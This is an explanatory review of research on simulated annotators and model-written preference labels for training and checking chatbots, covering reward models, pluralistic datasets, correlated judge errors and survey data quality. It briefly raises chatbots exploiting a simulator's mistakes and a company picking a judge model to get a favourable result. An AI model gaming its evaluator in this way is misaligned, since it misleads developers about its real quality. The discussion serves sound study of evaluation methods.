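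The researchers used these choices to train a much smaller model, Gemma 9B, in several ways. The ordinary method collects all labels first and then trains the reward model and the chatbot. The most efficient method updates both after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it generates 16 responses and selects for labeling the pair on which 100 slightly different reward estimates disagree most. It performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the ordinary method did with 200,000. Extrapolating from these results, Asghari and colleagues predict that a million labels used this way could match a billion used the ordinary way.

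The tenfold saving is a solid result for this simulator, but nobody has yet shown it with people. The simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model training assumes the same formula, which real annotators may not follow. The simulator's disagreements are all random, with no groups that have different preferences. The efficient method selects pairs with uncertain outcomes, and with real people some of those would be pairs on which groups disagree, where more labels would not produce a single answer. The same simulator also judged the finished chatbots, so the study cannot detect whether they tended to exploit its mistakes. The prediction for a million labels extrapolates well beyond the data.

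The study would have been hard to do with people, which is the best argument for simulation. Each method produces different responses, so each needs new labels, and the researchers tried many variants. Dubois and colleagues paid $300 per 1,000 human labels, and at that price a single run with 200,000 labels would cost $60,000. AlpacaFarm's simulated training labels cost $6 per 1,000. Simulated annotators are also available immediately and don't change between runs, so a difference in the results must come from the method or from chance.

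Researchers can also give simulated annotators a known preference or level of care, which they cannot do with people. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an annotation screen that breaks long responses into short claims and links similar ones. They first used simulated annotators with an adjustable error rate and found that the screen should help most when annotators are unsure. In a later test with 160 people, accuracy against an existing set of labels rose by 4.7% overall and, consistent with the simulation, by 6.4% for people who were uncertain. The screen added 18 seconds to each comparison.

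### Responses that are too similar to reveal a preference

Labels from any source can only show preferences about how the available responses differ. If every hotel room in a survey had a harbour view, the weight people give to the view would cancel out of the logit formula, and no number of answers would reveal it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found this problem in the way developers usually collect preference labels.

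Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each. For most requests, the four included a traditional response and a secular one, or one that emphasised security and one that emphasised self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets of four included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security.

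A simple remedy, asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. To test whether the added variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the responses according to a chosen set of values, such as traditional values. Llama models trained on independently written responses barely moved towards those values, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When trained on the deliberately varied responses, they beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

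GPT-4o both provided the labels and judged the results, so these figures don't show whether people would be satisfied with the trained models. The design does isolate the effect of the responses, because the annotator's preference stayed the same throughout. The finding means that simulated labels have little value if the responses are all alike.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt, which is impossible in most earlier datasets because only one person answered each prompt. Such data are expensive because annotators earn $28 to $90 an hour, and the dataset still covers only five countries.

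### Preference labels made from survey answers

A developer who wants labels from more countries can start from existing surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey, which includes interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The first version uses 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match their country's population in sex, age and education. The researchers kept only questions about what people should do, such as whether family should come before work.

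A language model receives one person's demographics and answers to a group of related survey questions. It writes a realistic request for advice, a response that fits the person's answers and another that contradicts them. A second prompt expands the responses to the length of normal chatbot replies. This produces about 500,000 preference labels. The survey answer determines in advance which response counts as preferred, so no annotator, human or simulated, compares the two. In a check of 50 examples, 98% matched the person's answers.

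Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the chatbot itself, without a separate reward model. They then had GPT-5 Mini rate the chatbots' answers to 900 dilemmas from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with each country's results in GLOBE, a separate study that measured nine cultural dimensions among middle managers. The error fell in all five countries, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). For India, the researchers also tried labels based on invented personas from an existing collection.

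| Training data for India | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| About 5,000 labels from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 labels from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All labels from survey answers | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal numbers of labels, real survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as invented personas did. This is good evidence that the survey adds information the language model would not have supplied. However, the comparison covers only one country, and the personas were selected from the collection only because they contained the word "india".

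People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the trained chatbots with the original. They picked the trained version as more typical of their country's values in 66% of comparisons, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The researchers could not run this test in Malaysia and Zimbabwe because the online panel had too few people there. This shortage is a practical reason to use simulated labels, but it also means that nobody has checked the chatbots for those two countries with the people they are meant to represent.

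A second test compared the survey-based chatbots with chatbots trained on the human labels from Community Alignment. Evaluators in India chose the survey-based chatbot 62% of the time, even though the other had about three times as much training data. Evaluators in Brazil were split almost evenly. These results do not show that simulated labels are better than human ones, because the evaluators judged which response was typical of their country. That is much closer to what a values survey measures than to what Community Alignment records, which is the response a person liked.

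The labels preserved most of the differences between countries, but training removed most of them. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated responses. The finished chatbots kept only 18% of the distance between countries on the GLOBE dimensions, or up to 30% when trained on the preferred responses alone, without the contradicting ones. This harm has been demonstrated, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better labels alone would not prevent it.

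The labels may also have a scale error, although Agarwal and colleagues did not test for one. The prompt tells the language model to take sides and avoid neutrality, so the response labeled as preferred may be forceful even when the person's opinion is mild. The survey answer gives the direction of the person's preference but not how strongly they would prefer one full response to another.

### Human and simulated labels on the same responses

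The most direct comparison has people and a language model label the same responses to the same prompts. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) did this with 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs. They trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, or on both, and tested how well each model predicted new preferences.

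The human labels alone gave the best predictions, and the Gemini labels alone gave poor ones, even though there were more than twice as many of them. Combining the two gave better predictions than the Gemini labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. Training on simulated labels therefore produced a demonstrably worse reward model here.

Gemini's labels could have done badly because of wrong trade-offs or only because they were too uniform, and the test doesn't show which. It measures log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If 60% of people prefer A, a reward model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. One that predicts 95% has a loss of 1.23, although it ranks the two responses correctly. Measuring how often each reward model ranks a pair correctly would help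 to separate the two explanations.

Driss and colleagues then weighted each training example and adjusted the weights to improve predictions on a small set of high-quality labels. With weights, the Gemini labels came much closer to matching the human ones, and using both beat using human labels alone. Simulated labels can therefore help if the developer has some good labels to show which simulated ones to trust. Training on simulated labels first and then fine-tuning on a small set of good ones may not be enough. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers prove that even slight errors in a synthetic labeller can make the trained model rely on irrelevant features, and that fine-tuning doesn't fully remove this reliance.

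Human labels can also be unsuitable for the purpose. The reward model trained on all of the Arena votes had a loss of 0.66 on preferences about science, maths and coding, hardly better than a coin flip, and weighting reduced it to 0.56. For summarisation and dialogue, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that chatbots trained on AI feedback can match those trained on human feedback, at a much lower cost.

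None of these comparisons reports results separately for groups of annotators, so the claim that simulated labels make reward models serve minorities worse remains an inference. Related evidence is mixed. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) trained image classifiers on labels that record how people's answers were divided. These classifiers were unsure about the same images as people were, while classifiers trained on synthetic labels were not. But the images showed handwritten digits, where disagreement comes from bad handwriting rather than different values.

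*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four labelling tasks. It found that how often a model agreed with annotators depended mainly on how much people disagreed with one another, and less on the annotators' demographics. The study concludes that models can label such data without substantial harm to particular groups. This conclusion may not carry over to reward models, because leaving out a minority is most likely to change which response wins when a text divides people, and a minority view need not belong to any one demographic group.

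The Community Alignment dataset would allow a direct test of simulated preferences as training data. Researchers could simulate annotators with backgrounds matching those of the human annotators and have them label the prompts that at least ten people answered. They could then train one reward model on the human labels and another on the simulated ones, and compare how well each predicts the choices of new human annotators in each country and age group.

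## Simulated preferences as a check on feedback data and models

Developers also use simulated people to check finished work. A model can read a set of preference labels and approve the ones that look right, or play the user while the developer tests a new chatbot. Such checks are cheap, but a high score provides very little independent confirmation if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

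### Why agreement between two models can mislead

Suppose two models label the same pairs of responses, and on 80% of pairs each model picks the response that people prefer. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and they disagree on 32%. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which the models agree, 94% of the labels kept are correct (64 / 68).

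If the two models make identical errors, they agree on every pair. The developer discards nothing, and 20% of the labels are still wrong.

| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | Pairs on which they agree | Correct labels among those |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

For a given accuracy, the more often two models agree, the less their agreement proves. A developer who wrongly assumes independent errors will also overestimate the models' accuracy, a, by solving

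a² + (1 − a)² = share of pairs on which they agree

Agreement on 80% of pairs then implies an accuracy of 89%, and complete agreement implies that neither model ever errs.

The risk is greatest when the same model provides the feedback and does the checking. When GPT-4 did both in the AlpacaFarm experiments, the results showed no sign of over-optimisation. Using another company's model as the checker helps only if it makes different errors, and often it makes the same ones. Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini all valued the hotel lounge above the harbour view, although real guests valued the view most. A developer needs some pairs labelled by people to find out how many errors two models share.

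### An assistant trained on 1,000 personas

A proactive assistant offers reminders and suggestions unprompted, so it has to judge when an interruption is welcome. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained one without records from real users. They took 1,000 adult personas from a public collection generated from American census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At suitable moments the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated user judged whether it was appropriate, gave reasons and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 examples for training Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

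The researchers compared the personas with the collection they came from and found a close match, but that collection is also synthetic. They also compared the activities with a national survey of how Americans spend their time. The activities covered the same broad categories, but work made up 24% of the synthetic activities and 6.5% of the real ones.

Five people then rated 600 of the generated preferences. All five rated the same 100 examples, and the other 500 got one rating each. The raters marked 67% as usable, 25% as borderline and 8% as unusable. On five-point scales, the average score was 4.0 for realism and 3.9 for how well the preference matched the persona. Xuan and colleagues treat these ratings as evidence that the preferences are plausible, and leave it to later work to test whether they are realistic for each persona.

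A preference can be plausible for a described person without being the one that person holds. A retired nurse who walks her dog every evening might want no interruptions during the walk, or she might find it a convenient time for reminders. A rater would probably accept either preference. If 55% of people like her want quiet and 45% want reminders, but the simulator writes the first preference for 95 of 100 such personas, every example would pass, and an assistant trained on them would stay silent for the people who wanted reminders. Raters can't find this error by judging one example at a time, because it is in the overall proportions.

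The raters were also simulating, in a sense, because they weren't the people described and had to rely on their own ideas about retired nurses or young parents. If they shared the model's stereotypes, their approval would have the same weakness as approval by a second model.

A simple test would be to swap preferences between personas engaged in the same activity and have people rate the new combinations. If the match still scored close to 3.9, the original score would not be evidence that the preferences fit particular personas. The study gives some reason to expect a score that high. Training on 100 personas instead of 10 improved the assistant's timing, but training on 1,000 brought no further improvement. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated similar preferences.

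They also tested the assistant with 34 real people. Each participant saw ten everyday situations with two responses, one from the personalised assistant and one from a version without personalisation, and chose the more appropriate one. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time. They did not know which personas the responses were meant for, so the result shows that the responses suited people in general, not that the simulator had correctly guessed what each persona wanted. The personas resembled American adults as a whole, but 29 of the 34 participants were under 35, and 20 had a master's or doctoral degree.

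### Simulated users in tests of agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task, such as changing a flight booking, in several steps, and it often has to ask the user for information. Testing every new version with real users is slow, so developers have another model play the user. But the simulated user may be too easy to work with. If it gives every detail in its first message, an agent that never asks questions can pass the test and then fail with customers who forget to mention their booking number.

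Results can also depend heavily on which model plays the user. Xuan and colleagues tested the same trained assistant with three simulated users. The timing score is the share of moments at which the assistant's decision to interrupt or stay silent matched what the simulated user found acceptable. The quality score combines the simulated user's ratings of the interactions.

| Model playing the user | Timing | Quality (0 to 1) |
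|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.95 |

Xuan and colleagues expected the assistant to do best with GPT-4.1, which had also helped create the training data. In other parts of the study, the timing score with GPT-4.1 ranged from 81% to 92%, so the scores of 55% and 40% are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's ratings make the assistant look excellent, even though the assistant's timing was worst with Llama as the simulated user. A developer with only these figures can't tell whether the assistant is ready for release.

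Even the 88% is hard to interpret. Before training, the assistant's timing matched GPT-4.1's judgements only 14% of the time. The assistant has only two options at each moment, so reversing every decision would have scored 86%. If the untrained assistant almost always made the same decision, such as interrupting, then always doing the opposite would work about as well as the full training method. The study did not test such a fixed rule.

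Xuan and colleagues use the simulated users to compare training methods, not to estimate how satisfied real users would be. Simulation can achieve this more modest aim, as AlpacaFarm showed by ranking training methods almost exactly as people did. But an assistant trained on GPT-4.1's simulation of a user has an advantage when GPT-4.1 also simulates the user in the evaluation, so the ranking needs checking against real users too. They would have to try at least two of the methods in the same situations and judge the timing at each moment. The 34 participants compared finished responses, so their choices cannot show which of the three simulated users was closest to real ones.

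### Judging research proposals

A laboratory that wants AI to do safety research needs a way to pick promising proposals, because a poor choice can waste months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make this choice as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals.

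Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched only an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident. It rose to 77% for the final test, which also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A stricter measure, possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs, gave 83%.

Two people who have just discussed a proposal may share the same mistake. Baig and colleagues avoided this form of circularity by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had talked separately. However, because of the filtering, the test covers only proposals about which someone felt sure, and human agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower.

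The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can show that models do worse than the researchers but can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

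Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents, so strong general ability doesn't guarantee that a model can predict these researchers' preferences. A laboratory that used Fable 5 to choose between two proposals would pick the one researchers prefer about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip.

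However, a model that disagrees with experts may still be right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by results. Models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments on a given problem differs from choosing between proposals, so the two findings don't conflict.

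They do suggest judging models by different standards depending on their purpose. An experiment can eventually show that experts backed the wrong proposal, and a model that disagreed with them would then deserve credit. But a model meant to represent people's preferences can only be judged by how well it matches them, because no experiment can show that a traveller is wrong to like a harbour view.

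### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

Developers often use model-written labels to answer a question about a whole dataset, but labels that are mostly right can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot is more evasive than the old one, when in fact 20% of each chatbot's responses are evasive. A model labels 5,000 responses from each. It flags every evasive response, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the old chatbot's other responses and 10% of the new one's, perhaps because the new chatbot's responses are longer. The model therefore labels 24% of the old chatbot's responses and 28% of the new one's as evasive, and the developer wrongly concludes that the new chatbot is more evasive.

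The labels are 96% accurate for the old chatbot and 92% accurate for the new one. The measured share of evasive responses is 24% for the old chatbot and 28% for the new one. This difference is more than four standard errors, so the developer would confidently conclude that the new chatbot is worse. Labelling more responses would only make the false result look more certain.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of error occurs in social science. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models' labels for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.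 The risk was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed with one another.

A dishonest researcher could get almost any result by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. A company choosing a simulated judge for its own product could do the same, and a reader couldn't tell from the final result.

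Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections, such as those used for synthetic surveys, also controlled false positives, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

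However, a test with so few labels can easily miss a real problem. Suppose the new chatbot gives evasive responses 28% of the time instead of 20%. If people label 100 responses from each chatbot, a standard significance test will miss the difference about three times in four. Baumann and colleagues found that even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong. 100 labels are a bare minimum for a safety test, where missing a harm may be worse than a false alarm.

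### Inconsistent annotators

Human answers have to serve as the standard, but some don't express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Some annotators have no view but give a rating because the task requires one. Others form a view on the spot and might answer differently if the question were reworded. Still others have a stable view but understand the task differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative when other annotators take it to mean emotionally supportive.

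Repeating a question can reveal whether a person's answers are unstable, and rewording it can reveal whether they depend on the phrasing. Neither reliably reveals whether the person interprets the question differently than researchers intended, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently. To detect that, researchers have to compare how groups respond to several related questions, or ask people how they understood the task.

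Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent annotators' errors did not cancel out. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A simulator tested on this data could therefore be scored right or wrong on nearly a fifth of prompts depending on which annotators are considered reliable.

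The 18.6% doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong before the exclusions, because excluding people at random would also reverse some close votes. The right comparison is the reversal rate under random exclusion. Exclusions can also remove genuine opinions, for instance if people who find the language difficult are less consistent and hold different views. They also make a simulator look better, because consistent people are easier to predict. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the simulator's score with and without the excluded annotators.

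### Bogus respondents in online panels

Some survey participants only want the reward and don't try to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people from online opt-in sources, which anyone can join. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station or used Fizzypress, an invented social network. 18% of participants answered yes to at least one.

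These respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, often falsely, so they distort the results for some groups much more than the overall results. Suppose 10% of a group really use a product, but 30% of the survey's supposed members of that group are bogus and say yes to everything. The survey result will be 37% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100%). A simulator that correctly gives 10% will seem to be off by 27 points, and one that exaggerates the group's use will seem more accurate.

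The survey also compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. One measure of quality was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions.

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening before the survey | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names to voter records | 64% | 12% |

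Matching names to voter records made the data worse, mainly because it removed people who preferred not to give their name and address, most of whom were genuine respondents. The other two methods helped, but they slightly increased the survey's existing overestimate of support for the Democrats, because the bogus respondents they removed tended to claim that they had voted for the winner of the 2024 election, Donald Trump.

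About 1% of the written answers appeared to come from AI, and Mercer notes that less obvious ones may have gone undetected. The survey was run in November 2024, and AI use has spread since then. If AI wrote some of the answers, a simulator could score well by matching another model's output, which would make the check circular without the researcher knowing. Recruiting people offline by random sampling largely avoids bogus respondents but costs more.

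### Fresh labels from new people

An adequate check needs new answers from people whose data the developer did not use to build the simulator. If the developer fine-tuned the simulator on some people's answers, or adjusted the prompt until the simulator's answers matched theirs, it will fit those people better than others, as Cummins's best settings did.

People should answer for themselves, without first seeing the simulator's answer. For the proactive assistant, researchers could recruit dog owners, night-shift workers and other people who fit the personas, describe the same situations to them, and ask whether they would welcome a reminder. Comparing the share who say yes with the share the simulator predicts would reveal the kind of error the five raters could not detect. Asking the same people some of the questions again later would give the test-retest ceiling.

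Results should be reported by group because an overall score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a simulator matches 83% of 900 labels from a majority group and 53% of 100 labels from a minority. Its overall score is 80%, but it barely beats chance for the minority. The margin of error on that 53% is about 10 percentage points, and narrowing it to 5 points takes about 400 labels, preferably from many different people. At the $300 per 1,000 labels that AlpacaFarm paid, 400 labels would cost $120. Recruiting the right people can be harder than paying them, as PLURAL found in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.
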